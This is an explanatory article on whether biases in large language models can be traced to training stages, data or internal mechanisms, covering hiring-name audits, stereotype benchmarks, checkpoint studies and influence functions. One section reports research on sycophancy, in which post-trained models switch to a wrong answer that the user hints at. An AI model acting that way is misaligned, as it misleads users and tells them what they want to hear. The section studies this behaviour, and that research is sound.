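# Can AI biases be traced to their sources? Interpretability, the opacity of large neural networks, and accountability

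## What makes a large neural network opaque, and what counts as tracing a bias?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by running the program on examples and adjusting each number in the direction that reduces the program's errors. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on neural networks called language models, and employers have begun to use similar models to screen job applicants.

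Large networks also pick up systematic preferences that nobody intended. A model may rate the same résumé higher under a man's name than under a woman's, or favour the longer of two equally good answers. Developers can usually measure such a tendency once they look for it, but finding where it came from is much harder. Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs.

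### Parameters, activations and the stages of training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which is a small calculation. It takes some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

One common choice of $f$ returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1, and a constant of zero, the neuron's output is 2. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and the outputs $a$ are its activations. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. (Engineers also call the constant $b$ a "bias", an unrelated use of the word.)

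A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

Most developers say little about how they make such a model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for its family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the models learned to predict text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web crawls, academic papers and other sources. They were then trained on a further 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and after that on long documents in a shorter stage. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a text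 but unreliable at following instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and shifts probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining. For one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) counts about 2.3 million example answers and 200,000 preference pairs. These datasets still have a disproportionately large effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training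 and to extra computation when models are used.

Developers save copies of a model during training. These copies, called checkpoints, record what the model was like before and after each stage.

### Three kinds of opacity

People call a system opaque when they cannot follow its workings. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three reasons for this. A company or state may keep the system secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to read it, or the computation may be a bad match for human reasoning, combining so many quantities, in a form not designed for a reader, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) divides opacity further, into eight sources. Burrell's division is still useful for thinking about bias because it separates the opacity that disclosure can remove from the opacity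 that would remain.

Publishing a model reduces secrecy, but how much depends on what the developer releases. An open-weight release contains the final parameters and usually leaves out the training data. A fully open release, such as Olmo 3, adds the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. Developers have commercial reasons to avoid fully open releases, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes their incentives to keep important information proprietary. Publication doesn't give people the expertise to understand a model, but a court or a newspaper can hire an expert.

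The mismatch with human reasoning remains. The philosopher Will Fleisher points out that large neural networks are opaque even to their developers, because they are highly complex and because people train them instead of programming them.

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why it generally gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. To find out which properties cause which kind, Søgaard starts with a simple model that everyone agrees is transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short chain of if-then rules), and adds one property at a time. Making the tree enormous is enough to create inference-opacity, since nobody can keep track of a million nested rules. It does not create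 training-opacity, because a person can still work out any single rule from overall statistics of the data. Training step by step on small random batches creates training-opacity without inference-opacity. A network with only two parameters is easy to read, yet each parameter may depend on thousands of examples and on the order in which they came, which developers often do not record.

On this account, size and stepwise training are therefore each sufficient for one kind of opacity. Søgaard concedes that there is no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity. A more important limit for the study of bias is that the definitions cover only what an expert can tell "on inspection", by looking at the network. An expert with instruments and experiments may find out much more.

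### Explanations, interpretations and two senses of "bias"

When a recruiter wants to know why a model rejected an applicant, software can highlight the words in the résumé that moved the score most, or the model can write a justification. These are methods of explainability, which gives reasons for an output, usually without examining the internal computation. Interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a network represent and compute, for instance whether some pattern of activations stands for the applicant's gender. Fleisher complains that there is little agreement on what either term means, but the difference is real. An explanation can sound right and still be wrong about the computation. Søgaard describes a trade-off in which a shorter and clearer account of a network is more likely to misstate what the network does.

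Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define bias neutrally as a systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact relative to some standard. Whether a bias is statistical or moral depends on the standard, and an algorithm can have either kind without the other. Their running example is a university's model for predicting which students will succeed. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, predictions based on first-year grades will tend to be lower for them. Using those predictions to refuse places harms these students, but using the same code to decide who gets extra support may help them.

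Here, a bias is a systematic shift in a model's outputs that is either caused by some attribute of the input or part of the model's general behavior, such as a tendency to favor long answers. A social bias concerns groups of people. Measuring a bias cannot by itself settle whether it is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry distinguishes complaints that a person was treated worse than others from complaints that a person was not treated as they should have been. A hiring model that rejected everyone would show no gap between groups, but every qualified applicant could still object to it.

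### What tracing a bias means

Tracing a bias to a source means making a causal claim that the bias would have been different if the source had been different. If $B(s)$ is the size of the bias when the suspected source is in state $s$, and $B(s')$ is its size when the source is in state $s'$ and everything else is the same, then the source accounts for $B(s) - B(s')$. For example, if a gap of five percentage points would have been one point without a certain batch of training examples, that batch accounts for four of the five points.

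Finding the same stereotype in the training text and in the model is not enough to trace the bias to that text, since the model might have acquired it elsewhere. Removing training examples to see whether the bias changes can also mislead. If two batches of examples would each have been enough to produce the bias, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Some changes also remove a bias without addressing its source. An instruction to ignore names might remove a hiring model's bias, but the preference did not come from the lack of that instruction.

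*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for tracing outputs to their origins, treats training data and internal structure as separate sources. For both, it measures how much an output's probability changes when the source changes. But its formulas apply to single outputs, and a bias is a pattern across many outputs, each of which may look normal on its own.

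The word "source" is also ambiguous. Someone asking where a bias comes from may want to know whether it exists, which stage of training produced it, which examples or rewards did, or which internal mechanism carries it. These are four depths of tracing, and an invented case shows how they differ.

### One hiring model at four depths

An employer sends a language model 10,000 pairs of résumés. The résumés in each pair are identical except for the name, which suggests one of two ethnic groups. The model selects 30% of the résumés with names from the first group for interview and 25% of those with names from the second. Qualifications cannot explain the gap of five percentage points, because they are the same in both groups.

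*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this design to test 14 real models. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of profiles, with distinctively Black or distinctively White names, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Only pairs with split decisions contribute to the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-named applicant got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named one did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. No later model significantly favoured White names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and one favoured women over men by 5.80. A gap of five points is therefore fairly large for a test like this, but plausible.

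Even claiming that a bias exists raises a causal question about what the model is responding to. A name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, every model gave higher estimates for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the female ones had words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied this descriptive wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest.

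A model that shows no bias in a simple test may still show it in realistic conditions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed when realistic details were added, such as company names and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%.

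Suppose the employer's gap is real and the developer has kept its checkpoints. Running the same 10,000 pairs through each checkpoint might give a gap of half a point in the base model, one point after supervised fine-tuning and five points after preference tuning. That would place most of the change in preference tuning. The comparison is rough because a base model may not answer yes or no when asked, so the tester has to compare the probabilities it assigns to the two words. Earlier stages may also have contributed, since preference tuning may have brought out an association the model learned in pretraining.

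Outsiders can do this only with models whose developers release the intermediate copies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, used the OLMo and Apertus families for that reason. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, including some that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had no intermediate copies of the models they audited. Their suggestion that changes in post-training reversed the racial gap after 2023 is plausible, but the finished models they compared also differ in size, data and developer.

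A developer who knows that the bias arose in preference tuning still has 200,000 preference pairs to search. Perhaps 4,000 of them reward answers that express doubt about applicants with gaps in their employment, and names from the second group are common in those pairs. The direct test is to repeat preference tuning without them and measure the difference between the groups again. If it falls from five points to one, the developer has found examples that account for four of the five points. The same test applies to a suspect reward in reinforcement learning.

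Nobody can afford to retrain a large model to test every suspected source of bias. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, which they price at $2.75 million. Post-training took only about nine of those days, so testing a suspected source in the pretraining data costs far more than testing one in the preference pairs. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of the data instead, for example with influence functions, which are formulas for how a model would change if one training example counted for less. Søgaard cautions that two networks trained on the same data in a different order will be shaped by different examples. A finding about 4,000 preference pairs may therefore be true of one training run and not of the next.

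The remaining depth concerns the finished model as it reads a résumé. The applicant's name alters some activations, and those activations lower the probability of an invitation. To show that a particular set of activations carries the bias, a researcher has to change them and measure the effect on the gap in interview rates. One method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Karvonen and Marks did something similar with directions, which are patterns across many activations that represent one concept. They located directions that correlate with race and gender, neutralised them while the model ran, and measured the interview rates again. The differences typically fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%.

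That is good evidence that the biased decisions depended on those directions. It does not show which part of the network produces the preference, since a later part may turn information about race into a lower score, and removing the information would stop this without identifying the part responsible. It also provides no evidence about training. Søgaard imagines two networks with identical parameters, one trained and the other filled in at random by a computer that happened to produce the same values. Both contain the same mechanisms, but only the first has training examples to trace.

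## At which stage of training do biases appear?

In the invented hiring case, most of the bias arose during preference tuning, but studies of real models more often trace bias to pretraining. Separate studies of errors of judgment and social stereotypes both concluded that pretraining shapes a model's biases most and that post-training mostly adjusts them. That holds up fairly well for the biases they measured, but some other biases hardly exist before post-training.

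### Swapping the instruction data

Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational judgment. In the framing effect, for example, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equally good. Language models show similar patterns. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) linked these patterns to instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), but did not determine whether they start there or in pretraining.

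Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to settle this by swapping instruction datasets between two base models, the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's public instruction dataset is Tulu 2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on both datasets, a design they call cross-tuning. If the biases come from instruction data, OLMo and T5 should show similar biases after training on Flan. If they come from pretraining, OLMo should show much the same biases whichever dataset it is trained on.

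They trained each of the four combinations three times, each time with a different random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They then tested every model for 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each. A test case gives the model the same decision twice, once neutrally and once with a trigger. In the anchoring test, the model must decide what share of a resource to allocate. In the version with the trigger, it must first say whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the trigger shifts the model's answer in the direction it typically shifts people's answers, and close to zero if it makes no difference.

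Changing only the random seed changed some scores substantially. For status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, the three copies of T5 trained on Flan scored −0.01, 0.05 and 0.52, while the official version scored 0.86. A single fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about where a bias came from. Averages over three seeds were more stable, but they correlated only moderately with the official models' scores (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

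To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector, that is, as the coordinates of a point in a space with 32 dimensions. Models with similar biases lie close together. The researchers divided the points into two groups by base model, then divided them again by instruction dataset, and measured how well each division separated them. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance to the other models in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group, the score is

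$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An average near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and an average near 0 means no real separation.

Grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. The base model clearly matters more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still low. In raw distance, models with different base models were about 12% further apart than models that shared one, while the difference for instruction data was about 4%.

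Belief bias gives a more concrete picture. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether its logic is valid. These are the average scores over three seeds on the version of the test that uses valid arguments:

| Base model | Trained on Tulu 2 | Trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the instruction dataset made almost no difference to the bias, but changing the base model reversed its sign. Before instruction tuning, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), so the bias appeared during fine-tuning, but the base model determined its direction. A developer who only compared checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning would blame the instruction data, but replacing that data would not remove the bias.

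OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, so the effect attributed to pretraining could come from any difference between the two base models. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a smaller set of additional ones. This might understate the effect of instruction data, so they also tested six fully fine-tuned models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu 2 or another set of conversations, ShareGPT. Grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, against 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. The pattern is the same, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible division would come up by chance one time in ten.

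### Stereotypes form early in pretraining

Comparing finished models cannot show when during pretraining a bias forms. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints of openly released models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their main benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, pair a sentence expressing a stereotype (for instance, that Italians are lazy) with one reversing it (that they are diligent). The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability, and 50% counts as neutral.

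These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters. A step is one update of the parameters, and mid-training is a shorter stage of training on selected data after the main part of pretraining.

| Checkpoint | Share of pretraining completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| Step 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% |
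| End of mid-training | – | 59.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | – | 59.1% |
| Final assistant | – | 59.7% |

The score rose by 13.6 points during pretraining, and 12 of those points came in roughly the first 7% of the steps. The model's ability to predict text also improved fastest during this period. The other models in the study showed a similar pattern.

The untrained network in the first row of the table has learned nothing about any group of people, so a measure of stereotypes alone should put it near 50%. On pairs about religion it scored only 21%, presumably because of the form of the sentences, such as how many tokens their words take up. By the end of pretraining the religion score was 43%. Judged against 50%, the model would appear to lean against religious stereotypes, although training had moved it a long way towards them. The change since the start of training is therefore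 better evidence than the distance from 50%.

### Co-occurrence as a source of stereotypes

Why so early? Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are frequent word patterns, which a model picks up in the course of learning to predict text. To test this, they measured how strongly words go together in the pretraining data, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

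Here $P(u)$ and $P(v)$ are the frequencies of two words, and $P(u,v)$ is the frequency with which $u$ appears within 40 words of $v$. Suppose that a corpus of one million words contains "Italy" 1,000 times, "lazy" 2,000 times and "diligent" 500 times. If "Italy" appears near "lazy" 16 times, then

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{16 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 2{,}000} = \log_2 8 = 3$$

If "Italy" appears near "diligent" just once, the same calculation gives $\log_2 2 = 1$. The difference of 2 means that, once the frequency of each adjective is taken into account, "Italy" goes with "lazy" four times as often as with "diligent". (The study also adds one to each count, so that words that never meet do not break the formula.)

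Yahia and colleagues computed this difference for the sentence pairs and compared it with the models' preferences, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no relationship between the two. From step 2,000 onwards, the models tended to show stronger stereotyped preferences on pairs with stronger stereotyped associations in the corpus. This was true on both benchmarks, for OLMo 2 1B and for Pythia 1B, a research model trained on different data. In OLMo, the relationship stayed fairly stable through the later stages of training.

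The timing fits the explanation well, but this is still a correlation, and the same texts may convey a stereotype in ways that counting neighbouring words would miss. Yahia and colleagues also report that bias scores rose and fell with skill at predicting text, with a correlation of 0.90 on CrowS-Pairs across the pretraining checkpoints. That adds little, because any two quantities that climb quickly and then level off will correlate strongly.

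Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, found a similar link between gender and jobs. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo 7B, and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the model write short texts about each occupation. The base model's texts closely followed the corpus's gender associations but exaggerated them, so co-occurrence was a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. On a scale from 0 (an even split between the genders) to 0.5 (all one gender), the corpus averaged 0.25 and the base model 0.35.

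### Seeds, data recipes and architecture

A better test of the data's role is to change the data and train again. Interpreting the result requires knowing how much the bias varies when the data stay the same. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of Pythia 410M, a smaller model, that differed only in their random seed. Across the copies, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 points, and the score for pairs about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, from 45.83% to 65.28%.

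Two developers with the same data and code could therefore reach opposite conclusions about their models, but the difference could be due to chance. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so the gap comes to 14 pairs. If each model had picked the stereotyped sentence at random 57% of the time, the average score, the results would have had a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, close to the actual 5.9. Many near-ties falling one way or the other would explain this variation, even if no seed produced a general bias about appearance.

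To study the effect of data, Yahia and colleagues used 25 one-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a collection that varies the pretraining corpus but keeps the architecture and training budget fixed. Some of the models were trained on mixtures of two corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline. As the share of DCLM-Baseline rose from zero to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, the StereoSet scores were 60.97%, 61.82%, 61.40%, 63.49% and 61.92%. The model trained on 75% DCLM-Baseline was more biased than the models trained on either corpus alone, so the corpora did not contribute to the bias in proportion to their shares.

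The rise in the middle of these five scores may be due to chance rather than an interaction between the corpora. The scores span only 2.52 points, while the ten Pythia seeds spanned 2.94 points on the same benchmark, and Yahia and colleagues tested only one seed per recipe.

Removing a source also gave mixed results. Without Reddit, gender scores moved closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Whether Reddit makes a model's racial bias better or worse, and by how much, therefore depends on the benchmark. Keeping only the 10% of documents that an automatic quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

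Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their data show that this would be hard. None of the 25 recipes produced a StereoSet score below 59%, although none was designed to reduce bias.

The design of the network seems to affect bias less than the training data does, but the evidence comes from very small models. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, trained 162 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Wikipedia text. CrowS-Pairs scores did not change significantly with the number of layers or the number of attention heads, the components that draw on earlier words in the text. Changing the formula for attention had a slight effect. The date of the text mattered more. With standard attention, models trained on Wikipedia from 2018 scored 34% on average, and those trained on Wikipedia from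 2020 scored 47%.

Kabir and colleagues also mixed in 1,000 stereotyped sentences, at most 0.07% of the training data. The average score of their small transformers rose from 43.3% to 52.4%, but that of somewhat larger models, with 12 to 14 million parameters, did not rise. Most of these scores are close to those of the untrained networks that Yahia and colleagues tested, so the small transformers may have learned too little for their architecture to make a difference.

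### What post-training changes

Post-training barely changed OLMo 2 1B's overall CrowS-Pairs score. Between the end of mid-training and the final assistant, however, the score for race fell from 60.0% to 56.3%, and the score for nationality rose from 53.2% to 57.9%.

Yahia and colleagues also tested whether post-training changes where stereotypes act in the network. They used activation patching on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from three families, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. After scrambling the word for the group or occupation, they restored the original activations at one place at a time and measured how much of the stereotyped preference came back. The places that mattered were much the same before and after post-training. Restoring the base model's activations in the post-trained model worked almost as well as restoring its own, and vice versa. Post-training changed the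 strength of the preferences modestly and in no consistent direction. For example, stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

One reason may be that post-training barely altered these networks. Yahia and colleagues compared the weights of OLMo 2 1B before and after post-training and found a typical similarity of 0.995, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. Developers now put more effort into post-training than they did for small open models like these, and the study doesn't rule out that heavier post-training could change more.

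Thaler and colleagues found that post-training had a much larger effect. When OLMo 7B wrote about the 220 occupations, its average distance from an even gender split fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.21 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 0.25 after preference tuning. This average does not show that the imbalance also reversed direction, with the final model over-representing women in most occupations. The post-training data are a plausible cause. In the preference pairs, gendered words had an average imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers, compared with 20.4% in the rejected ones. However, some of the change may come from the prompts, since the base model completed unfinished sentences while the later versions answered questions.

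Post-training preserved stereotypes in one study and reversed a gender imbalance in the other, most likely because the two studies measured different things. Sentence-pair benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to text that somebody else wrote. Thaler and colleagues looked at what the model writes, which is what post-training is meant to change. A model can write about more women overall and still keep its associations between gender and work. Jobs traditionally held by men still showed a smaller increase in female words than other jobs did. For someone who reads the model's answers, though, the text matters most, and a sentence-pair score can miss a large change in it.

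Yahia and colleagues also tested the models on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. Early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. A model that picks a letter regardless of the question will look unbiased, because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly across the letters. The finding that stereotypes form early therefore rests only on the sentence-pair tests.

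### Biases that post-training creates

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, follows a different pattern. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied it in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, along with other cases in which an irrelevant cue sways a model. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a remark by the user that the answer is probably C, or a few examples with wrong solutions. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

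The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped about 5,950 times, compared with 11 times for its base model. The base models in the Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 families also flipped less than 4% as often as their post-trained versions. This is nearly the opposite of what Itzhak and Yahia found, but it fits research on how rewarding models for pleasing answers can create new biases.

Some of the gap may be an artefact. A base model that favours one letter whatever the question will not flip either, and Yahia and colleagues found this habit in OLMo 2 7B, one of the families that Gupta and colleagues tested. But Gupta and colleagues also checked whether they could predict, from a base model's activations, which questions its post-trained version would flip on, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cue improved the prediction by only 0.01 to 0.09 over the question alone.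 In post-trained models, the corresponding directions outperformed random ones by 0.20 to 0.31. Base models thus contain at most a weak version of this bias.

The fifth family, Qwen2.5, does not follow this pattern. Its base model flipped about 5,580 times, compared with 3,680 for its post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. This could carry a habit learned in one model's post-training into the next model's pretraining, but the researchers could not test whether it caused the result.

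Pretraining can also influence the rewards used in post-training. Developers often build a reward model, which scores answers during post-training, from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that differences between the pretrained models persisted after preference training, across different sources and amounts of preference data. A checkpoint comparison would place the resulting bias in post-training, when the reward took effect, although part of its cause lies in the pretraining of a different network.

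## Can a bias be traced to particular training documents?

Comparing checkpoints can show that a stereotype formed early in pretraining, but that still leaves billions of documents that might have caused it. Training data attribution tries to narrow the search by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behavior. In several experiments, researchers removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model, which changed its behavior more than removing random examples did. These methods do worse when a model could have learned the same thing from many scattered texts, as is probably true of most stereotypes.

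### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

The direct test is to remove one document, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. It needs a separate training run for every document tested, and Olmo 3's pretraining data would come to 5.9 billion documents at 1,000 tokens each.

Influence functions estimate the result without any retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and in 2017 Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula by giving one example a slightly different weight. Let $L(\theta, z)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts the example $z$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. Now add a small extra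 weight $\varepsilon$ to one of the examples:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, z_i) + \varepsilon\, L(\theta, z)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, this is ordinary training, which gives the parameters $\theta^*$. If $\varepsilon$ is $-1/n$, the extra term cancels the contribution of $z$, which is the same as removing it. Calculus shows how fast the best parameters move as $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero. Extending that rate in a straight line to $-1/n$ gives an estimate of how far the parameters would shift without $z$:

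$$\theta_{-z} - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$, gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, $H$, describes the curvature of the average loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, makes the shift larger in directions where the curvature is low, because moving the parameters in those directions raises the average loss less.

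For example, suppose a model with one parameter estimates the mean of 2, 2, 2 and 10. Its loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, and training gives $\theta^* = 4$. The gradient for the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift the estimate by $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$. Retraining on the other three numbers moves the estimate from 4 to 2, a shift of −2. The predicted shift is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples when only three are left. With a million numbers, this error would be one part in a million of the true shift, but it grows again if a researcher removes a large share of the data at once.

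A shift in parameters matters only if it changes what the model does. If $\varphi(\theta)$ is a number that measures the behaviour of interest, the estimated effect of removing $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \varphi(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

Most studies use the loss on a single piece of text, called the query, as $\varphi$. A developer tracing a hiring bias could instead use the average difference in the probability of "yes" across 10,000 pairs of résumés. The difference in interview rates would not work, because it stays the same under tiny changes to the parameters and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain the same problem for counts of right and wrong answers on tests of grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*.

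### Approximating the curvature of a large network

The loss of the one-parameter model has a single lowest point, and training reaches it. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the loss of a large network, by contrast, is often flat or even curves downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train these networks until the parameters settle. In a flat direction the curvature is zero and has no inverse. Researchers usually get round this by adding a small constant to the curvature, but the formula then estimates something slightly different from the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of the result of retraining without it.

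The Hessian is also far too large to compute. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a small network with 100 million parameters would have a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that avoid computing it in full. GradSim ignores curvature and scores an example by how similar its gradient is to the query's. TrackStar gives less weight to directions in which the gradients of many examples and queries are large, so that features common to most text count for less. K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time. It assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the error signals at its outputs, which lets it replace the layer's full matrix with two smaller ones. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full matrix has about 348 billion entries, while the two smaller ones have 1.2 million between them.

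Storage is another obstacle. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that the gradient for one training example takes up 16 gigabytes in a model with 8 billion parameters. The gradients for 200,000 preference pairs would fill 3.2 petabytes. Heo and colleagues developed a compression method that needs less than 16 kilobytes per example, which would reduce the total to about 3 gigabytes. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they checked the compressed influence scores against retraining. On OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, they checked only that the compressed scores matched uncompressed ones, so how well either predicts retraining at that size remains unknown.

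### Do influence functions find the right text?

Earlier studies of pretraining data had mostly looked at the top-ranked examples and judged whether they seemed relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues set up a test in which they knew the right answer. They trained models of the GPT-2 type on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For each of four grammatical patterns, they used an automatic filter to split the corpus into sentences that contained the pattern and sentences that did not. They trained one model on everything and another on the sentences without the pattern. Both models then chose between pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. These are the results for the largest models, where guessing would score 50%:

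| Acceptable and unacceptable sentence | Accuracy with full corpus | Accuracy without the pattern | Correct sentences among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |

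For the last column, the researchers kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had apparently made the difference in those cases. They then ranked a sample of 5 million sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set. K-FAC did best on all four patterns and GradSim did worst.

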